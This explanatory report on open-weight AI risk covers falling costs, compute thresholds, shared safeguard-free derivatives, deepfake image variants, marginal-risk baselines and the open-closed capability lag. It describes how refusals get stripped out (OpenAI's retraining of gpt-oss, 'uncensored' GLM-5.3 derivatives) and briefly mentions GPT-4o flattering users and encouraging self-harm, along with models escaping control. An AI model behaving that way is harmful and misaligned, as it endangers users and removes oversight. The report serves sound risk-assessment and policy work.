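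Falling prices matter for assessments that treat high running costs as a protection. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in computing. If the price of equivalent work fell by a factor of 5 to 10 in a year, the same attack would cost $100 to $200, provided the browser had not become harder to attack. An assessor can reasonably count the $1,000 cost as an obstacle for a casual attacker in October 2026, but should not assume that the cost will still be an obstacle a year later.

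### Models on home computers and the memory shortage

Some people do not need to rent a server. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The analysis, preserved by Longterm Wiki, covers models with up to about 40 billion parameters on the newest card. Epoch AI compared models on scientific knowledge and general ability, but warns that developers may tune small models for the benchmarks, in which case the real lag would be somewhat longer.

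If Epoch AI's estimate also applied to cyber skills, a model as good as Mythos Preview would run on the card it used, the RTX 5090, between October 2026 and April 2027. GLM-5.3 is much too large for that card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. The model has 320 billion parameters, and its weights alone take up 160 gigabytes in a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each parameter. A smaller model would have to have the same skills before people could use them on an ordinary gaming computer.

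Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities and look for suspicious activity. This could work for someone who rents a server to run GLM-5.3, but someone who runs a model on their own graphics card has no cloud company to do these checks.

Phones and computers instead became more expensive in 2026 because data centres bought so much memory. Memory limits the size of the model that fits on a device, so a shortage slows the spread of local models in particular.

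The effect of higher device prices is probably small compared with the fall in the price of capability. If a device cost 30% more but a given task needed a fifth as much computing, the cost of doing the task on it would still fall by about three-quarters. This calculation fails if people can no longer afford enough memory to hold the necessary model. Even without a shortage, hardware does not improve steadily. Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation took over.

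### Legal thresholds fixed in training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can apply these thresholds before anyone has tested a model, and developers can tell whether a planned model will exceed them.

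But the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute needed falls sixfold each year, so another developer could match it with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A new model with this capability could therefore fall well below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after about 15 months.

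The performance effect suggests that new dangers will usually appear first in the largest models. A fixed compute threshold can still catch these models because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. It is much less suitable for catching every model with a particular dangerous capability, since later models need less compute to reach the same capability and may come from developers with fewer resources for safety.

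Training compute also doesn't fully measure what a model can do in use. Neither threshold includes the computing that users use for repeated attempts or a more elaborate agent harness. Running V4-Pro 840 times for $1,000 would not bring it closer to either threshold.

The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate models below it on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year from 2027. But to keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower their compute thresholds about sixfold each year. That would bring in many small developers whose models were far behind the frontier, so regulators relying on compute alone have to choose between covering old dangers and limiting the number of companies that must comply.

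## Communities that modify and share open models

Sharing modified models helps people with little skill use a capable model, just as lower prices help people with little money. Once someone has modified an open-weight model and uploaded the new version, called a derivative, anyone who can run it can use the modification without knowing how to make it. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts about three million models. Most are harmless or useful, but some do things that the original developers tried to prevent.

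### How one person's skill reaches many users

Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor. Ordinary users do not change the weights, skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to the original developer's.

An assessor who considers each tier separately might find that ordinary users lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards and that few teams have it. Both findings could be correct and the overall risk estimate could still be far too low, because one skilled team can publish a version without safeguards for all the ordinary users. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the interaction between tiers more important than any single tier.

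Suppose a developer makes a model's safeguards so durable that removing them costs $20,000. Few individuals would pay that. But if one group pays it and uploads the modified model, 5,000 people could download it for free. A test of how much effort one attacker needs to remove the safeguards would give the same result before and after the upload, even though the number of people able to use the blocked capability would have risen from a handful to 5,000.

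Users of a shared model still need hardware that can run it. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary gaming computer, so users of a modified version have to rent a server or find a host that offers it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Image generators are much smaller, and many run on home computers.

### Image generators made to depict real people

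Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and Black Forest Labs' Flux, released in August 2024, are families of open-weight models that turn text into pictures. People can train them further on photographs of one person, usually by adding a small file that leaves the original parameters unchanged. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the public variants made to depict specific people. For ethical reasons, they generated no images and worked only from the models' names, tags and descriptions.

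They first collected every variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. An initial check showed that these variants were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it includes some errors, and it omits variants that people made privately or shared elsewhere.

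In a second count, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on two sites, excluding variants with few downloads. About 2,080 targeted an identifiable person.

| Base model | Site | Variants examined | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion | Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
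| Flux | Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |
| Flux | Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

The percentages for Civitai are not fully comparable with Hugging Face's, because on Civitai the researchers examined only the small add-on files, which most deepfake makers use. But the difference between the two base models appears on both sites. New "Celebrity" uploads also jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux combined better pictures with cheaper customisation. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

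In the second count, 96% of the variants depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 97 depicted women, most of them actors or musicians. Some targets were hardly public figures, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many variants seemed intended for sexual images, but few uploaders said so. They tagged 14.5% as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude". Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to be vague.

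Making a variant took little skill. Some uploaders reported using only 20 photographs, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer. But all the "Celebrity" variants came from just 2,804 accounts, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per account. Some people downloaded many variants, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. The average still suggests that even modifications that are easy to make spread mainly through sharing.

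### What the image models' developers had documented

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) checked the technical reports of popular open-weight models for five kinds of safeguard: careful selection of training data, training that makes a model resist tampering, tests of a model after tampering, staged release, and methods for tracing copies. The report on the first Stable Diffusion models mentions none of them. The only technical report on a Flux model, published after the Oxford study, has one to three sentences on training data and nothing on the other four.

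Neither report describes a test of what people could turn the model into, though Casper and colleagues note that developers may have taken precautions they did not write down. Such a test would have been simple for Flux in 2024, since people had been making variants of Stable Diffusion that generate images of celebrities on Civitai for almost two years.

### How the hosting sites responded

At the time of the Oxford study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 variants there that probably broke this rule. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models of those people, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest example pictures. Civitai did better with its stricter rule on minors. The researchers found no variants for realistic pictures of minors,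 and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Better wording and more active enforcement could probably have reduced the number of deepfake variants too.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* raised the issue in July 2025, and a Hugging Face spokeswoman responded that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. A year later, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the site's Spaces, tools that run in a web browser and remove the last technical barrier for ordinary users, who don't need to download anything or have a suitable computer. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in a photograph when given a plain request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated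 by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

### Text models without safeguards

People also share language models that no longer refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site.

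Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards does not necessarily break this rule, since its maker may have had another purpose. In early October the site took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November the same uploader still offered another, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. A different uploader described a third derivative as built for offensive security and said the model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and kept others.

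The uploaders' figures are advertising, and the derivatives may add less than those figures suggest. GLM-5.3's refusals were already easy to get round, so a derivative mainly saves its user from having to learn how. A derivative of a model with strong safeguards would make a bigger difference. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called models with their safeguards removed "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone is different.

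### Listings, downloads and harm

The figure of 6,500 is a count of listings and does not show how many people downloaded the models, how many listings are duplicates, or how capable the models are. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so all the models in the July count came from earlier releases. The danger from models of this type could have risen considerably since then, even if their number had stayed the same.

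Downloads are better evidence of spread, but they don't measure use, since someone may download a file several times and never use it, or download it once and make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues had lifetime downloads for Civitai but only monthly downloads for Hugging Face, so they could not directly compare the two sites' totals.

AI Forensics came closer to measuring use. It also set up its own Spaces, and it reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual and that 83% of those, or about 60% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the report, caution that the findings rely partly on a language model's judgements and do not cover private Spaces. The requests went to general image-editing tools, so they are weak evidence of how people use the variants on Civitai.

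Downloading an image model can lead to harm much more directly than downloading a language model. A sexual picture of someone who did not consent can harm that person as soon as it circulates, and the person who made it needs no further skill. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, though the survey does not identify the tools used. Someone who wants to use an uncensored language model for a cyberattack still has to find a target, get past its defences and avoid detection. The 14.9 million downloads are therefore fairly strong evidence of harm to the people depicted, although nobody can say how much, while the 6,500 listings are weak evidence about cyberattacks.

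### Why developers cannot easily prevent or trace derivatives

Developers can try to build safeguards that survive modification. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these hold for only several hundred steps of further training when other teams test them, though researchers often describe defences that withstand thousands. An attacker might run even thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. Filtering the training data works better for some subjects, such as biological weapons, but whether it can work for hacking is unclear, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

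Safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital or small company that adapts a model for its own work and shares the result may therefore unknowingly pass on a less safe model.

Flaws in open models are also hard to correct after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. If OpenAI corrected a flaw in its open-weight gpt-oss models, the new version would help only those who chose to install it. The larger of these models had more than 3 million downloads a month.

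Tracing derivatives is difficult too. Developers can put a hidden mark in a model's parameters, but compressing the model, training it further or merging it with another can make current marks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' parameters to judge whether one descends from the other. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions of them, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. Comparison also works poorly for merged models because they have more than one parent, and uploaders may disguise a model's origin.

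Tse and colleagues therefore recommend full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for likely derivatives as well, including uncensored ones. A developer can estimate that risk by removing the model's safeguards in its own laboratory and assuming that everyone able to run the model will have the modified version. Such testing is rare. Among the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025, Casper and colleagues found reports of tests after tampering only for gpt-oss.

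### What the same communities contribute

Most of the sharing is unrelated to misuse. For about 90% of the Stable Diffusion variants in the Oxford study, the stated purpose was neither to depict a real person nor to generate sexual content. Communities adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and organisations with confidential data can run an adapted model on their own premises.

Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model for flaws and check the developer's claims about it. Some safety research requires direct access to the parameters, which ordinary customers of a closed model do not have. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

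Removing safeguards can help defenders, since a model that refuses every question about malicious code is of little use to someone who analyses such code for a living. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, and no public count exists to confirm it. But Woodward, who worries about free distribution, also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid some of the groundwork for removing refusals, wants researchers to be able to customise models without removing all the safeguards.

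### Acting at the hosting platforms

After a model's release, its original developer no longer mediates access to it, but a hosting platform often does. Platforms can see who uploads a derivative, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it. The Oxford study was possible because Civitai and Hugging Face make much of this information public. Tse and colleagues call such platforms the natural place to control access, by checking identities and monitoring use.

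Civitai's figures suggest that action against relatively few accounts could have a large effect. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one each, so the other half had uploaded about 96% of the total. Banned users can open new accounts, but they would have to upload everything again and regain their audience.

Quick removal matters because taking down a listing does not delete the copies that people already have. If 100 people a day download a derivative, removal after two days leaves 200 copies, and removal after two months leaves about 6,000. Some of those people may upload the file again, to the same site or to another with looser rules. Removal still makes the model harder to find for ordinary users, who depend most on a convenient download.

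Platforms have more control over tools that run on their own servers. Hugging Face could screen requests to a Space, as the provider of a closed model does, but it has no influence over a model on someone's own computer. Stan notes that the EU's planned ban on apps that undress people may not cover the tools on Hugging Face, because they do not have to be apps. Some officials have focused on the platform itself. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. A letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

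Uploaders can evade enforcement that relies on labels. The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed had its purpose in its name, and the uploader could have avoided attention with a blander one. If platforms remove only models labeled as dangerous, uploaders will learn to change the labels, and counts based on labels will fall without any change in what people can download. To prevent this, platforms would have to test the models. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because the models differ in design and new ones keep arriving. A platform could start with derivatives of the most capable models and those with the most downloads, which would be far fewer than three million.

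## Comparing a new model with those already released

Before releasing a model, some developers compare it with what people can already do using other models. If hackers can already download a model that builds exploits, releasing another with the same ability may add little risk. The result of this comparison depends on what the developer counts as already available, which changes whenever a competitor releases a new model.

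### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds compared with a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, records a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

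The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose a release would bring the expected number of successful attacks of some kind to 1.65 a year. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Attacks a year in the baseline | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Current closed models only | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Current closed and open-weight models | 1.50 | 0.15 |
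| Current models and a rival's model expected in six months | 1.60 | 0.05 |

A developer could report any of these four figures for the same release. The lowest is also misleading for the first six months, because the release adds 0.15 attacks a year until the rival's model appears.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen call a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available "post-AI". They found that developers do not consistently say which they use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is explicit in one place, its threshold on replacing scarce weapons specialists, where it gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Rival releases since then do not make that threshold harder to reach. Microsoft's 2025 framework compares a model with currently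 available tools, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises as new ones are released. Amazon's framework refers to "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) usually prefer to use marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system acting beyond human control. They also want developers to express the increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

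### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn them into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can retrain an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch.

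OpenAI first rewarded the larger of the two models for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, it also trained the model to search the web and to answer specialist questions, some of which required finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and a web browser.

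OpenAI then compared the retrained model with its own closed model o3 and, for biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable, and clearly ahead on one test of laboratory troubleshooting |
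| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, but neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of them. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them.

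The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. But OpenAI also used fairly small training sets and simple agent harnesses, so a determined group might have got more out of gpt-oss. The baseline also changed during the study, and the tests with SecureBio left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after that analysis was complete.

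OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. It says the results contributed to its decision to go ahead. It gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it.

It also argued from absolute capability. The retrained model generally did no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

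If there had been no other open-weight models, OpenAI could not have argued that people could already download something similar. The release would have been the first downloadable model at this level, so its marginal risk would have been larger. The argument from absolute capability would still have held, because it uses o3 as a measure of ability, whether or not the public has access to it. If o3 had not existed either, OpenAI would have had to rely more on comparisons with human experts, which were mixed. The retrained model scored higher than the experts on written questions about biological threats but lower on correcting laboratory protocols.

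### How small increases add up

OpenAI itself warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach dangerous levels of capability without any clear jump. Suppose each release may add up to 10% to the risk from the best model already available, and eight releases in a row use the whole allowance:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

Total risk is then 2.14 times its starting level, although every release passed. Under a fixed baseline, with total risk limited to 50% above the starting level, the first four releases would pass, since 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46, and the fifth would fail, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

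Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the allowance in absolute terms, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.10% and each release may add up to 0.01 percentage points, the chance can reach 0.18% after eight releases, or 1.8 times the original.

Real releases would not all use the full allowance, since many are weaker than the best available model. Defences may also improve in the meantime. But some increases are too small for tests to detect. Some of OpenAI's results had confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a developer who treats any difference within that range as no increase could approve a long series of real increases.

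Alaga and Chen warn that when developers use post-AI baselines, each new model may appear to add little risk while the combined risk from all models becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

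Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also count models their competitors have not yet released, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an example with three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%. Each can therefore truthfully put its marginal risk at 3.2 percentage points, although it has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe and all three could prevent one by stopping together.

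Meta's 2025 framework had this weakness. It classed a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two models would each be enough for an attack, neither meets that definition. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case in which a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

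### When holding back achieves little

There are still serious reasons to consider competitors' models. A developer who withholds a model when others already offer a similar one may give up its benefits, including those for safety research, without making anyone much safer. For example, withholding a model that is no better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits would do little to stop attackers who can run GLM-5.3.

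Anthropic extends the argument to model development. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is plausible, but it depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models.

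According to Williams and colleagues, misuse risk stays the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, citing research by Jones and colleagues on combining models. Switching can be hard when the alternative is a large open-weight model. For example, a criminal who cannot set up a server for GLM-5.3 might still be able to use a poorly guarded chatbot.

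The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose a company weakens its model's safeguards to the level of a competitor's, so that one conversation in a million leads to serious harm through bad medical advice. Over 100 million conversations, the company should expect about 100 serious cases. The total number of cases across both models would stay the same only if those users would otherwise have used the competitor's model. Risks of losing control of a model can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

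Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. A post-AI baseline instead compares a new model with the released models that enable the most risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

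### Clauses about a rival's release

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, at least six of which included clauses that referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Some of these clauses go further than the gpt-oss study because they can apply to models that have already crossed a danger threshold.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information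 to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI introduced it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The gpt-oss release did not depend on this clause, since OpenAI had judged the model below High. GLM-5.3 is closer to the situation the clause describes, because people can run the model without outside filters and easily get past its refusals. OpenAI would still have to show that GLM-5.3 meets OpenAI's definition of High. If it did, the requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would offer little reassurance, because almost any working filter would meet it.

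Anthropic has changed its approach more. In 2023 it allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 its policy was broader, and it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

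Anthropic dropped this clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force from 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, it still plans to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

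In an appendix, Anthropic makes further commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay development and deployment as needed to meet a high standard. "Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so an advance in hacking alone would not trigger either commitment.

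The old policy set requirements with an exception if a competitor was careless, whereas the new one promises a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. If a careless competitor has an equally capable model, neither condition holds, and Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. According to the policy, the situation that motivated the change, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had not yet arisen.

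GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It adds that the effect of the policy change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security against theft of a model's weights. DeepMind may adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This provision is easier to defend than a general exception, because an attacker gains little by stealing a model if an equivalent is free to download. But a stolen model might lack safeguards that the public alternative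 still has.

Applying any of these clauses requires information that a competitor may not publish. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Open-weight models are easier to assess because a rival can download them and test their capabilities and safeguards. With a closed model, an outsider may not see all the monitoring and could wrongly conclude that the competitor is less careful.

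### Changes that developers do not announce

Companies and outsiders who compare safeguards also rely on published frameworks, which change often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each material change, such as a new threshold or a weaker obligation, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn about it from the developer's account of the revision.

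Developers had published an account of what changed for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were undisclosed if the account had to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, and 30% were undisclosed if it only had to mention the type of commitment. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Excluding entirely new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all 12 revisions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. By the strict standard, developers were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

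Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of competitors. But it did not mention other changes, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up research had referred to acceleration, for example a doubling, "from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind changed this to "historical rates" and removed the figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The old wording fixed the comparison period, but under the new wording an assessor could include later years in which AI was already speeding up research. The same pace of progress might then no longer count as a substantial acceleration.

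The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Claude models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, which affects the strict figure most. When other Claude models recoded a sample, their codes also showed that most changes weakened commitments. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries and does not claim that the developers meant to hide anything.

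Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Without such a list, a company that wants to justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones has to compare the full text of each version to find out what the competitor currently promises.

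## Public measurements of how far open models lag

To judge how much risk a release adds, a developer has to know how capable the models people can already download are. Government institutes and research groups publish estimates of this, usually as an open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Few other external drivers have public measurements this well developed.

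AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

### How to calculate the lag

An evaluator runs the same tasks on open-weight and closed models, finds the earliest closed model that scored as high as the open-weight one, and subtracts the release dates:

lag = (release date of the open-weight model) − (release date of the first closed model with an equal score)

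For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on those tasks.

A graph of scores over time can show the best closed model so far as one line and the best open-weight model as another. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* illustrates this with Epoch AI's general index. The vertical distance is the difference in capability on a given day, and it can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

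### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI published its first estimate of the lag on 17 July. It used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, a subset that allowed comparison with older models. Each task measures a particular skill, such as breaking encryption or analysing a compiled program. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight usually need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gave each model ten runs on simulated networks, including the one on which Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in April.

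| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4-Pro's result on the network suggests a longer lag, because Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, was behind the best closed models of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks.

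In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. The lag therefore seems to have narrowed, but AISI gives only the range for 2025, and the newer estimate depends on two models.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time and also found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens the model's overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag was therefore about four months in cyber capabilities and six months overall.

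CAISI compared the models through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would solve the same task about 91% of the time.

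This method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. But it gives each model a single ability level, as if a model better at one kind of task were better at every kind. CAISI's own scores show that this is a simplification, since GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles but much worse at developing exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
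| ExploitBench: developing exploits | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
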